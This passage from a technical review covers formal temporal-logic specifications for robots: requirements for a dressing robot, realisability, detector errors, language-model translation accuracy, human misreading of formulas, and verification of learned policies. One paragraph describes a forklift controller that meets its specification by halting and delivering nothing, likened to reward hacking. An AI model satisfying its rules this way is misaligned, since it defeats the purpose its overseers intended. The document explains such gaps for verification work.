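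The team produced 117 distinct formal requirements. They split some sentences that contained several duties, but more often different sentences led to the same formula. For example, one recommendation in the hazard analysis was that the robot pause if the user moves while close to it. The team gave this the same formula as a rule that the robot pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision. This removes a duplicate but also changes the trigger. If a user shifts in her chair beside the arm, the robot would pause under the original recommendation, but under the formula it pauses only if it detects a potential collision.

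Most of the formulas concern prompt reaction (44 use "immediately") or order (38 use "before"). Under one "before" rule, the user must have been correctly dressed before the robot treats the task as complete. In LTL, "complete" must stay false up to and including the step at which "correctly dressed" first becomes true. If the garment then slips off the user's shoulder, the robot may still declare the task complete, because the garment was once in the right place. Another four requirements specify no timing, so FRET requires only that the response happen eventually. No finite recording can violate such a requirement, because the robot might still respond after the recording ends.

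The team replaced vague words with numbers based on the expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in others. A tick is one step of the logical clock, so its length in seconds depends on how the engineers connect that clock to the machine. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. If ten potential collisions arise in a session and the robot detects each independently with exactly that probability, it detects all ten only 35% of the time. FRET showed which numbers were missing, but it could not determine whether 0.9 was acceptable to the person being dressed.

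In one case, two requirements with different meanings were translated into the same formula. The first requires the robot to listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback, and the second requires it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became a rule that the robot stops its audio when it detects speech during the feedback. A robot that switches off its microphone during feedback never detects speech then, so it satisfies the formula without listening. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the formula loses this distinction, and recommend reading each formula together with its original sentence and hazard before merging requirements.

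### Whether any robot can obey all the rules

A set of rules is *realisable* if some controller can satisfy all of them whatever the environment does. This is harder than finding one trace that satisfies the rules. In the warehouse example from Abeywickrama and colleagues, a robot must never hit a wall. A trace in which the robot stands in the middle of the floor and the walls stay still satisfies this rule, but no controller can guarantee that outcome if the specification allows the walls to move.

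Programs can decide the question by treating it as a game between the robot and its environment, as *INPROVF* (2025) explains for a widely used fragment of LTL called GR(1). At each step, the environment chooses everything that the robot does not control, here the positions of the walls, and the robot chooses its move. The robot wins if it can satisfy its rules against every choice the environment makes. Without an assumption about walls, the environment can always win by moving one into the robot. Its winning plan is called a *counterstrategy*, and engineers can study it to find out which assumption is missing. In this case they would change the specification to

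(G walls_stay_put) implies (G not hit_wall)

If the formula is an implication whose left side assumes that walls never move, the robot can satisfy it by not driving into them. But if a wall does move, perhaps because it is a sliding partition, the left side is false and the whole formula is true, however often the robot hits something afterwards.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, used a program to construct controllers for a toy forklift that carries cargo between stations. One assumption was that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. In a version that read its sensors about every 50 ms, the distance sensor flickered near its threshold, so obstacles seemed to appear and disappear repeatedly. The controller was correct by construction only for environments that met its assumptions, and when the flicker broke this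 one, the forklift drove forward without stopping at obstacles.

An earlier version had the opposite problem, in that the forklift itself could make an assumption false. The specification assumed that a forklift moving forward would eventually leave the station. If the forklift was still at the station after one step forward, the controller stopped it for good. This made the assumption false, so the controller satisfied the specification without delivering anything. This resembles reward hacking in learned policies, although no learning was involved.

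### What the realisability check found

Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realisability check on the dressing requirements. FRET divides these into groups of connected rules. Among the safety requirements, four groups were unrealisable from the first time step, two checks timed out and one crashed. Three other categories had similar problems at the first step. The team concluded that the requirements specify too little about the robot's starting state.

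The "before" rule about correct dressing shows how this can happen. It requires "complete" to be false at the first step. If the checker treats "complete" as an input set by the environment, it can start out true, and the robot has then broken the rule before it moves. People reading the requirement would assume that a session starts with the user undressed, but the specification has to state this explicitly for the checker, just as it has to state that walls don't move.

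The check also found a real conflict between rules about spoken commands. One rule required the robot to confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others required it to use a second channel, such as gesture, as well as speech before confirming a command that was incomplete or hard to hear over background noise. If a user gives a command that is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot cannot confirm it in the same step and also use a second channel first.

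The team proposed changing the first rule so that the robot must use several channels before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the result, so it is unclear whether the change resolved the conflicts. The new rule also no longer requires the robot to confirm the command. It only limits when the robot may do so, which means a robot that never confirms anything satisfies it. Other requirements derived from the same hazard cover validation before the robot acts, so they may fill this gap.

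Even if the check had found no problems, it could have missed a contradiction between a safety rule and a communication rule, because the team checked each category separately. The check also ignores probabilities, so it treats a rule that must hold more than 90% of the time as if it must always hold. It is still worth running before training a policy, since no amount of training can make a robot obey rules that no controller could satisfy.

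### Predicates and what the robot detects

Checking a formula requires a way to determine whether its predicates are true. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a *labelling function*, which assigns to each state of the system the predicates that are true in it. This function can be exact in a mathematical model, but a working robot has to use a camera and a detection program instead, and these can be wrong.

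Suppose the hospital requires its delivery robot to move slowly whenever a person is within 2 m:

G (person_within_2m implies slow)

A visitor in a dark coat stands 1.5 m from the robot, against a dark wall, and the detector misses her. The robot passes at full speed. The log records "person_within_2m" as false, so the implication is true and the run satisfies the rule. The missed detection kept the robot from slowing down and also left no evidence in the log that it should have.

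A robustness score can hide the problem further. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, and it passes the undetected visitor at 0.3 m while the nearest person it has detected is 6 m away. The true robustness is −0.2, a violation, but the score calculated from the log is 5.5, which indicates a wide safety margin.

A false detection can also make a rule pass if the predicate is something the robot has to achieve. A robot that mistakes the linen store for the ward satisfies "F at_ward" when it reaches the linen store. In tasks with many steps, such an error may go unnoticed for a long time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, that an early mistake about what an object is may cause no trouble until the robot touches something much later.

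Engineers can reduce this risk by making a failed detection trigger a response, as in the dressing robot's rule that it must stop when it loses track of the user. However, this rule works only for someone the robot was already tracking, so it does not protect a relative whom the robot never detected. For her, the specification relies on the environment assumption that the detector reports everyone within 2 m. Engineers can test that assumption by comparing the robot's log with an independent record, such as footage from ceiling cameras, because an evaluation that uses the robot's own detector will repeat the detector's mistakes.

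### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic, so people don't have to learn FRETISH. Researchers usually check whether the output is *well-formed* and whether it has the right meaning, which is much harder to achieve. A well-formed output follows the grammar of the logic, so other programs can read it. An output has the right meaning if it holds on exactly the same traces as a reference formula.

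*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator on requirements from 13 fields, including robotics and medical devices. On new examples, 93.7% of its outputs were well-formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Older general-purpose models did worse, and GPT-4o got the meaning right in 14.7% of cases after seeing five examples. A program checked the translator's outputs and rejected any formula that no trace could satisfy or that every trace satisfied. According to the paper's breakdown, 71.6% of the wrong translations passed these checks, but the paper's overall pass rate implies about 81%.

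In a sample of 100 undetected errors, the most common fault was incorrect scope, where an operator applied to too much or too little of the sentence. Other faults included confusing "until" with similar operators and using the wrong predicate. These errors all produce formulas that look reasonable and that a verification program can accept without warning.

*LTLGuard* (2026) reports tests in which smaller language models were given relevant examples and a grammar blocked ill-formed output.

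| Model | Right meaning, model alone | Well-formed, with help | Right meaning, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.1% | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Phi3-mini-4B | 24.2% | 92.8% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4% | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Correct grammar is weak evidence of a correct translation. Three of the models produced well-formed output equally often, but the share with the right meaning ranged from 38.5% to 67.1%.

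Schön and colleagues rule out ill-formed output by having their translator answer multiple-choice questions about the instruction instead of generating text. The questions include whether there is a place the robot must never enter and which place that is. A fixed program then assembles the formula from the answers. The translator is fast enough to run on a small computer inside a robot, and on three benchmarks it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best language models that run locally. But a well-formed formula can still be wrong, and if the questions do not cover what the user meant, the translator cannot produce the right one. The design also leaves no way to ask the user for clarification, and the dressing team needed about ten hours of it.

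These accuracy figures are of little use for judging the hardest part of that team's work. Quansah and Bonnah supplied their translator with a definition of every predicate, and other tests replace predicates with placeholders such as "prop_1", so somebody has already decided what the robot can detect and what the terms mean. A model given "in a timely manner" would have to make up a number of seconds, and the resulting formula would be well-formed whatever the number.

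### Withholding doubtful translations

Most translators return a formula for every sentence, even when the formula is unreliable. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) add a step that can abstain. They gave GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, twenty examples and had it translate benchmark sentences. It got the meaning wrong in 42% to 55% of the STL sentences, depending on difficulty, and in 50% to 65% of the LTL sentences.

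Some of these errors probably reflect the benchmark's conventions, since a much smaller model trained on such data has an error rate of only about 2%. The benchmark also gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no translator could match them all.

The system decides whether to release a translation as follows.

1. It compares the instruction with earlier ones and sets it aside if it is too unusual.
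2. It translates the instruction and has a language model turn the formula back into English. Another model rates how well this English matches the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It translates the instruction five more times and counts the largest group of logically equivalent results.
4. It combines the two measures into a doubt score and returns the formula only if the score is below or equal to a threshold.

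With A for the rating and m for the size of the largest group, the doubt score is

½ [(1 − A) + (1 − m/5)]

If the rating is 0.9 and four of the five translations agree, the score is 0.15.

The two measures detect different mistakes. Disagreement between translations indicates uncertainty, but 37.5% of the STL translations on which all the attempts agreed were wrong. Translating the formula back into English can reveal some of these errors. In one example, an instruction required that if one thing happens, another must hold from 3 to 12 time units. The model attached the interval to the whole rule, so the rule applied only between times 3 and 12. The reference formula counts from each time the first thing happens. If an alarm sounds at time 20, the reference requires a response from time 23 to 32, while the model's version requires nothing. The system withheld this translation, although the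 instruction was clumsy enough that a person might have read it the same way.

To set the threshold, the researchers use calibration sentences with known reference formulas and choose a limit α on the share of instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula. With n calibration sentences, of which k receive an accepted but wrong translation, they pick the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

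For 200 sentences and a limit of 10%, k can be at most 19. Wang and colleagues prove that the limit then holds on average for new instructions if they come from the same source as the calibration sentences.

The limit applies to wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, including those on which the system abstains. With a 10% limit, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL sentences, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding the limit. The 29% figure matters more to an engineer who uses only accepted formulas. On the LTL sentences with the fewest predicates, where the model made the most errors, the system could not meet a limit of 15% or lower and abstained every time. When the researchers calibrated the system on sentences of one difficulty and tested it on another, accepted errors reached 15% in the worst case, above the 10% limit. The filter for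 unusual instructions did not improve this worst case.

Agreement can also be high when a sentence differs from what its author wanted. The system accepted "F p implies G not q" for an instruction of the form "if at some time p, never q", with a rating of about 0.96. Suppose p is "the fire alarm sounds" and q is "the robot uses the lift". A hospital manager would probably mean that the robot must not use the lift after the alarm. Under the formula, however, a robot that takes the lift in the morning breaks the rule if the alarm sounds that afternoon. Since the robot cannot predict whether an alarm will sound, it can be sure of obeying only if it never takes the lift.

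## Testing whether a formula says what was meant

The hospital manager could catch the mistake in the lift rule by reading the formula and noticing that it also covers trips before the alarm. Many researchers expect people to be able to do this, because a formula is short and its symbols have fixed meanings, unlike the weights of a neural network. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this ability and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

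### Spotting an unsafe specification

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such a test with 62 adults. Most came from the general public, and 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the constraints would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could obey the constraints.

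Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the hospital robot example, this would mean finding a trace in both L and A, when the question was whether any trace in L lies outside A.

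Some participants saw a given case as a raw formula, others as indented English or a decision tree. Most preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols probably don't explain the low score. Participants familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Across all participants, confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers, too little to be useful. An expert's confident approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right.

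The experiment doesn't give an error rate for hospital staff. Participants had only just learned the game, and a wrong answer cost them little more than a 67-cent bonus. A ward manager knows her corridors and may remember what has gone wrong in them. But the game also gave participants an exact definition of a good outcome, which the hospital doesn't have, and most of them still missed the losing plans when comparing L with a known A.

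### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied mistakes with individual LTL operators. The project began after two of them noticed an error in a roboticist's short introduction to LTL that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience caught. They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. When participants translated formulas into English, 23% of answers from one class of 57 students and 15% of the researchers' answers were wrong. When they translated English into LTL, as engineers do when they write a specification, 47% and 28% were wrong.

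The mistakes included the following, with examples here from the hospital robot.

- *A missing "always"*. This was the most common error in written formulas. "Alarm implies X halted", without G in front, applies only to the first step of the run, so the robot may ignore any later alarm.
- *An "until" that can wait forever*. About half of the students in that class overlooked that the second condition has to become true at some point, the catch in the rule about the jar.
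- *An "until" that switches something off*. Some people read "(not moving) U hatch_closed" as requiring the robot to move once the hatch closes. The formula allows it to stay where it is.
- *The wrong step*. People applied a condition one step too early or too late.

A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), compared three tasks. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

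| Group | Match a trace to a formula | Describe a formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course that uses temporal logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same class after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

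The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. In every row, though, people found it much easier to judge a trace than to write a formula. The traces were short and involved three on/off features, whereas a robot's log may contain thousands of steps.

### Practice and better displays

Siu's laboratory then tried to improve people's performance by having them work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, gave 55 people a simpler game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to stationary opponents. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups also had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, with three winning routes to support an answer of "valid" or one losing route to support "invalid". For one of these groups,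 a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing, and 67% with drawing and feedback. The differences were not significant, and drawing took about twice as long. Guessing would give 50% here, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 45%.

Drawing three winning routes may have encouraged the same mistake as before, because a specification that allows winning routes can also allow losing ones. When the specification was invalid, people who drew without feedback and answered wrongly were *more* likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them but didn't notice that a route could obey them and still lose. One participant took a more promising approach, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would prevent it.

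Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such edge cases, or having software display traces that satisfy the formula with very little robustness. For the corridor rule, such a trace would show the robot passing someone at almost exactly 0.5 m. This would help the hospital decide whether half a metre is enough, but it wouldn't draw attention to the fire exit, because the robustness score depends only on the distance to people.

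Other tools focus on the logic itself. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tutor that adapts its exercises to each learner's misconceptions. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows example signals for a formula so that its author can compare them with what she meant. The team that formalised the driving scenarios found it useful even though they already had a background in logic, but this is their own experience, not a controlled comparison.

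### Rules that pass because nothing triggers them

Software can find some faults without anyone reading the formula. Realisability checks test for rules that are impossible to obey, and vacuity, mutation and coverage checks test for rules that are too easy to pass.

Take the rule that the hospital robot must move slowly near people:

G (person_within_2m implies slow)

If the corridor stays empty all night, the rule holds at every step, however fast the robot drives, because a statement of the form "if a then b" is true whenever a is false. This is a *vacuous* pass, like the perfect score for the emergency-lane rule on German motorways.

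A program can detect a vacuous pass by making the rule stricter and checking it again.

1. It checks the original rule, which passes.
2. It replaces "slow" with "false", a condition that nothing can satisfy. The rule now means that nobody ever comes within 2 m.
3. If the new rule also passes, the robot's speed near people had no effect on the verdict, and the run is no evidence that the robot slows down for them.
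4. It restores "slow" and replaces "person_within_2m" with "true", so that the rule means "always move slowly". If this passes, the robot was slow throughout, and the run is no evidence that it reacts to people.

A vacuous pass is not always a fault, since a rule about evacuations should pass this way on most days. The engineer does, however, need to stage an alarm before relying on the result. But if 500 daytime runs in a busy corridor all pass vacuously, the detector is probably broken or someone has connected the predicate to the wrong sensor. Proofs need the same check, because a model of the hospital without any alarms satisfies every rule about what to do after an alarm.

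The check is less helpful when a detector fails only occasionally. If the robot detects one nurse, slows down for her, and then misses the visitor in the dark coat, the pass is no longer vacuous, so the check does not flag it. The check also works only on formulas that somebody has written, so it cannot reveal that the hospital has no rule about fire exits.

### Deliberate changes

In mutation testing, engineers deliberately change either the robot's behaviour or the formula and check whether any verdict changes.

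Suppose the hospital has the 0.5 m rule and a rule that the robot must come within a metre of the ward door in 600 seconds. In an accepted run, the robot stays at least 0.9 m from everyone, reaches the ward after 540 seconds and parks 6 m from the fire exit. An engineer copies the recording of this run several times and makes one change in each copy.

| Change to the recording | Distance rule | Deadline rule |
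|---|---|---|
| Robot passes a visitor at 0.3 m | Violated | Satisfied |
| Robot waits two extra minutes at the lift | Satisfied | Violated |
| Robot parks 0.4 m from the fire exit | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Robot drives twice as fast in an empty corridor | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Robot plays a different chime on arrival | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The rules don't detect the last three changes, so someone has to decide whether each one matters. Leaving the chime out of the rules is harmless. Where the robot parks falls in the specification gap, and its speed may too. The insufficiency check for SLEEC rules could find such a trace only after someone had named the concern, whereas here the engineer only has to vary where the robot parks and show the result to someone who knows the building. But there are countless possible changes, most of them harmless, and reviewers who have just dismissed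 fifty harmless ones may not look carefully at where the robot parks.

Changing the formula mainly shows whether the test runs can distinguish between versions of it. If the engineer raises the distance threshold from 0.5 m to 0.8 m, the accepted run still passes, because the closest distance was 0.9 m. This run gives no reason to prefer either threshold. To choose between them, the hospital needs to judge a run in which the robot passes someone at, say, 0.6 m.

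In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) change formulas to match known misconceptions. Random changes often produce nonsense that nobody would have meant. Their example is "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". If the motor also has to be off on arrival, the formula must include this. Their altered version leaves it out, as would an author who believed that "until" already implied it. If both versions give the same verdict on every test run, the tests can't show which one the author needed.

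### How much of a run the rules examine

Coverage measures how much of a run could have affected a verdict. Suppose the hospital's log records eight quantities, including speed, battery charge, the position of the tray lid and the distance to the fire exit. The two rules use only the distances to people and to the ward door, so they cover a quarter of the quantities. An engineer who reviews the other six will see the distance to the fire exit and may ask why no rule mentions it.

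A count of the quantities mentioned is easy to inflate. For example, a rule that the distance to the fire exit must never be negative would raise the count without restricting the robot. A stricter measure combines coverage with mutation by counting a quantity as covered only if some change in its value would change a verdict.

Engineers can also calculate coverage over time. Once the robot reaches the ward after 540 seconds, nothing it does later can break the deadline rule. For the remaining 98% of an eight-hour night, only its distance from people can affect a verdict. Someone who saw this would ask what the robot is supposed to do all night. Engineers can also list the conditions in the operational design domain, such as each corridor by day and by night, and count how many were included in the test runs. This identifies untested conditions but not missing rules.

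A high score can be misleading if the log is incomplete. If the hospital never recorded the robot's distance from the fire exit, the rules could cover everything in the log and still allow the robot to block the exit.

### Asking about a trace instead of a formula

Since people judge traces more reliably than they write formulas, a program can keep several candidate formulas and ask about a trace on which two of them disagree. This is a *distinguishing query*. For the lift rule, the candidates might be

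F alarm implies G not lift

G (alarm implies G not lift)

The two formulas give different results for a day on which the robot takes the lift at nine, the alarm sounds at three, and the robot stays out of the lift from then on. The one beginning with F rejects this day, and the one beginning with G accepts it. The manager only has to decide whether the robot did anything wrong that day, and she doesn't need to see either formula to do so. If she answers no, the program discards the formula beginning with F.

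*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) extends this to millions of candidates, using a version of LTL for finite traces.

1. The user labels a few initial traces, ten in most of their experiments, as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with these labels, and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
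3. It picks a rival formula and searches for a trace on which the rival and the guess disagree. If there is no such trace, the two are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the user labels the trace. Her answer eliminates either the guess or the rival, along with every other candidate that disagrees with it.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't distinguish any remaining candidate from its guess.

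One of their examples is a robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the program's guess allowed two pickups in a row, so the program presented the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" to the simulated user. The user rejected it, and the rival formula, which was correct, became the new guess. The whole process took 16 labels.

In tests on 36 target formulas, with five runs for each, the program found a correct formula in all 180 runs. Including the initial labels, it needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could present any sequence of events for labelling, and 12.5 when it was limited to sequences that were possible in a simulated environment. The largest number in any run was 32.

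A shortcut that compared the guess with only three rivals per round was less reliable. Depending on how the program ordered the rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 unrestricted runs and in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in simulated environments. Across the different orderings, 135 runs in these environments failed, and 60 random tests per formula detected only three of the failures. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, so a formula can be wrong in a way that ordinary test runs almost never reveal.

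The program can also prompt users for hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". When the program used hints to narrow its search, correct ones reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but incorrect ones lowered its success rate to between 54% and 74%. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first was safer, because a wrong hint then eliminated none of them.

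### What the user has to supply

The simulated user never made a mistake. A real user who mislabels one trace may eliminate the correct formula for good, because the program keeps only candidates that agree with every label. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is about 44%. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and mistaken labels to future work. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider labelled examples so error-prone that they replace them with multiple-choice questions. Their paper, *Choose, Don't Label*, concerns ordinary programs instead of temporal logic.

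Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested distinguishing queries on people, using a tool called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas for a sentence, the tool adds variants, and the user classifies traces until at most one candidate remains. They argue that asking people to approve a finished formula leads to meaningless confirmation, and that asking too many questions leads to errors. In their experiments, PICK worked significantly better than showing people the candidate expressions. The participants in the LTL study knew almost nothing about the logic. According to Prasad and colleagues' presentation of the work, these participants needed a median of 8 classifications with 3 candidates, 10 with 7 and 13 with 9.

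The right formula also has to be among the candidates. Roy and Huang's targets had a size of at most 7, counting each operator and each predicate, and the program was given the size to within one. By the same count, the formula that FRET produced for a dressing robot that loses track of its user has size 12. Searching up to that size would be impractical with Roy and Huang's method, because allowing formulas up to size 9 produced 31 million candidates in one run and used 3.4 GB of memory. PICK avoids the long search by taking its candidates from a language model, and it reports a problem if the user's answers eliminate all of them. This check helps only if one of PICK's questions exposes the fault that the candidates share.

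The need to keep the fire exit clear would be hard to discover this way. If the candidate formulas cover only distances to people, the program chooses traces to compare those distances and may never show the robot parked by the door. It might do so by accident, for example in a video where the robot passes a visitor at 0.6 m and then parks across the exit. The fire officer would reject the run because of the parking, but a program choosing between minimum distances of 0.5 m and 0.7 m would treat her rejection as evidence for 0.7 m, and the robot could still park across the exit.

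## Verifying a learned policy against a formal rule

After people have agreed on a formula, engineers still have to check whether the policy obeys it. They want evidence that P, the set of traces the policy produces, lies inside L, the set of traces that satisfy the specification. They can prove this for a mathematical model of the robot, search for a run that breaks the rule, or estimate from test runs how often violations occur. Most of these methods use the robustness of an STL formula, which measures by how much a trace satisfies or breaks the rule.

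### Computing robustness

A program computes robustness from the innermost part of the formula outwards.

- The predicate d ≥ 0.5 has robustness d − 0.5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For "a until b", the program considers each time at which b might become true. It finds the smallest value among b's robustness at that time and a's robustness at all earlier times, then picks the time for which this value is largest.

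Suppose the hospital robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from people, and its log records distances of 1.2, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.9 m. The margins are 0.7, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4 m, so the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.05 m. If the scanner can be wrong by 0.1 m, the true distance at the third reading may have been 0.45 m, which breaks the rule. The log also doesn't show what happens between readings. With a reading every 0.1 s, a robot and a visitor approaching each other at a combined 2 m/s could come 0.1 m closer and move apart again before the next reading.

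Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring a margin. *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* presents a method that tightens the formula by a chosen amount and then checks the result as an ordinary yes-or-no question. To cover a scanner error of 0.1 m, the hospital would check the rule "always at least 0.6 m away".

Robustness is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. If the robot must also stay below 1 m/s and does so by 0.04 m/s, "and" takes the smaller of the two margins, 0.05 m and 0.04 m/s, and returns 0.04. With speed in km/h, the speed margin would be 0.144, so "and" would return the distance margin of 0.05 instead. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) avoids this dependence on units by scaling the quantity in every predicate to a range from −1 to 1, although someone still has to choose the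 scales.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends robustness as a measure for evaluating learned policies, because a program can compute it without a person watching each run. In simulation, the program has the exact position of everything. On a physical robot, it has to rely on joint sensors and classifiers, so the score can be wrong when a classifier misses a person, as with the visitor in the dark coat.

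### Computing every state the robot can reach

Reachability analysis covers infinitely many runs at once by computing with ranges of states. It requires the network's weights, a model of how the robot moves, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states.

1. The program computes a range that contains every command the network could give in the starting states.
2. It uses the model of motion to compute a range that contains every possible next state.
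3. It repeats both steps until the end of the period that the rule covers.
4. If none of the ranges overlaps with the unsafe states, every run of the model satisfies the rule.

The ranges have to be at least as large as the true ones, and the excess can build up. Suppose a robot approaches a stationary visitor under a simple policy that sets its speed once a second to 0.5 × (d − 0.6) m/s, where d is the distance in metres. A robot 2 m away moves at 0.7 m/s for a second, which leaves it 1.3 m away. The table covers all runs that start between 2.0 and 2.2 m away.

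| Time | True range of distances | Range from a simple calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 to 2.2 m | 2.0 to 2.2 m |
| 1 s | 1.3 to 1.4 m | 1.2 to 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 0.95 to 1.0 m | 0.75 to 1.2 m |
| 3 s | 0.78 to 0.8 m | 0.45 to 1.13 m |

The simple calculation pairs the shortest distance, 2.0 m, with the highest speed, 0.8 m/s, although the policy outputs that speed only at 2.2 m. The calculated range of distances after three seconds extends below 0.5 m, so the program cannot confirm the rule, even though the robot never gets closer than 0.6 m. Such a verifier is *sound*, because every policy that passes satisfies the rule in the model, but *incomplete*, because some policies that satisfy the rule do not pass.

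Manganaris and colleagues describe the same accumulation of errors in early verifiers for neural networks, which enclosed a network's outputs in boxes. Later tools, including newer versions of Verisig, approximate the network with a polynomial and so keep track of which command belongs to which state.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, applied Verisig to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipe. Its policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, or about 1,200 adjustable numbers in total. It received two measurements and produced one turning angle. The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for 30 seconds:

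G[0,30] ((y > 10) and (y < 50))

They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 2,000 regions, each 0.1 m by 1 degree, and checked each region separately. When they simulated the original policy from ten starts in each region, 8,910 of the 20,000 runs broke the rule.

They then repaired the policy by making random changes to its weights. They kept a change only if the rule still held in simulated runs from the regions that were already safe. A change also generally had to improve robustness in the region under repair, but the method accepted some that reduced it, to avoid getting stuck. When they ran Verisig again, every region that had passed before still passed, and the method had repaired 81.4% of the failed regions. On a second problem, in which a simulated car has to climb out of a valley, it repaired only 23.5%.

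"Repaired" is a weaker claim than "proven safe" here because it includes regions where all 100 simulated starts succeeded but Verisig could not complete a proof. The proofs assume that the vehicle travels at a constant 0.4855 m/s, measurement noise is negligible and the equations of motion are exact. A sea current could invalidate all three assumptions.

Engineers can also compute backwards, from the unsafe states to every state that might lead to them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats this as a game between the robot and a worst-case disturbance. The traditional method solves the game on a grid whose size increases exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, four variables require 100 million points and six require a trillion. To handle larger systems, researchers train another neural network to approximate the solution, but someone has to check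 the approximation before it can count as a proof.

Manganaris and colleagues also describe a method that needs less knowledge of the network. It simulates the policy from many closely spaced starts and estimates how quickly robustness can change between them. Suppose the starts are 0.1 m apart along a line, and robustness changes by at most 2 m for each metre the start moves. Every start in between is within 0.05 m of a tested one, so its robustness can be at most 0.1 m lower. If the lowest tested value is 0.15 m, every start in between has a robustness of at least 0.05 m and satisfies the rule. This conclusion depends on the estimated rate of change, which may be too low if the policy reacts abruptly in a small region that the simulations missed.

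### Barrier functions

A *certificate function* assigns a number to each state, and we can use its properties to prove something about every run without computing the runs step by step. A certificate that the robot never enters an unsafe state is called a *barrier function*, B. For a robot that acts in discrete steps, three conditions on B are enough to prove this.

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the robot may start.
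2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is any state that can follow x under the policy.

The robot starts with B at or below zero, and by the third condition no step can take B above zero. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the robot never enters one.

For the simple policy above, B(d) = 0.6 − d meets all three conditions. It is at most −1.4 at the start and greater than 0.1 wherever the robot is closer than 0.5 m. One second later, the distance is 0.5d + 0.3, which is at least 0.6 whenever d is at least 0.6. The robot therefore obeys the 0.5 m rule for as long as it runs, which the simple range calculation could not confirm for even three seconds.

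The third condition also depends on an environment assumption, because the new distance is 0.5d + 0.3 only if the visitor stands still. If she can walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, she could cover the remaining 0.6 m in less than a second, so this B is no longer a barrier function.

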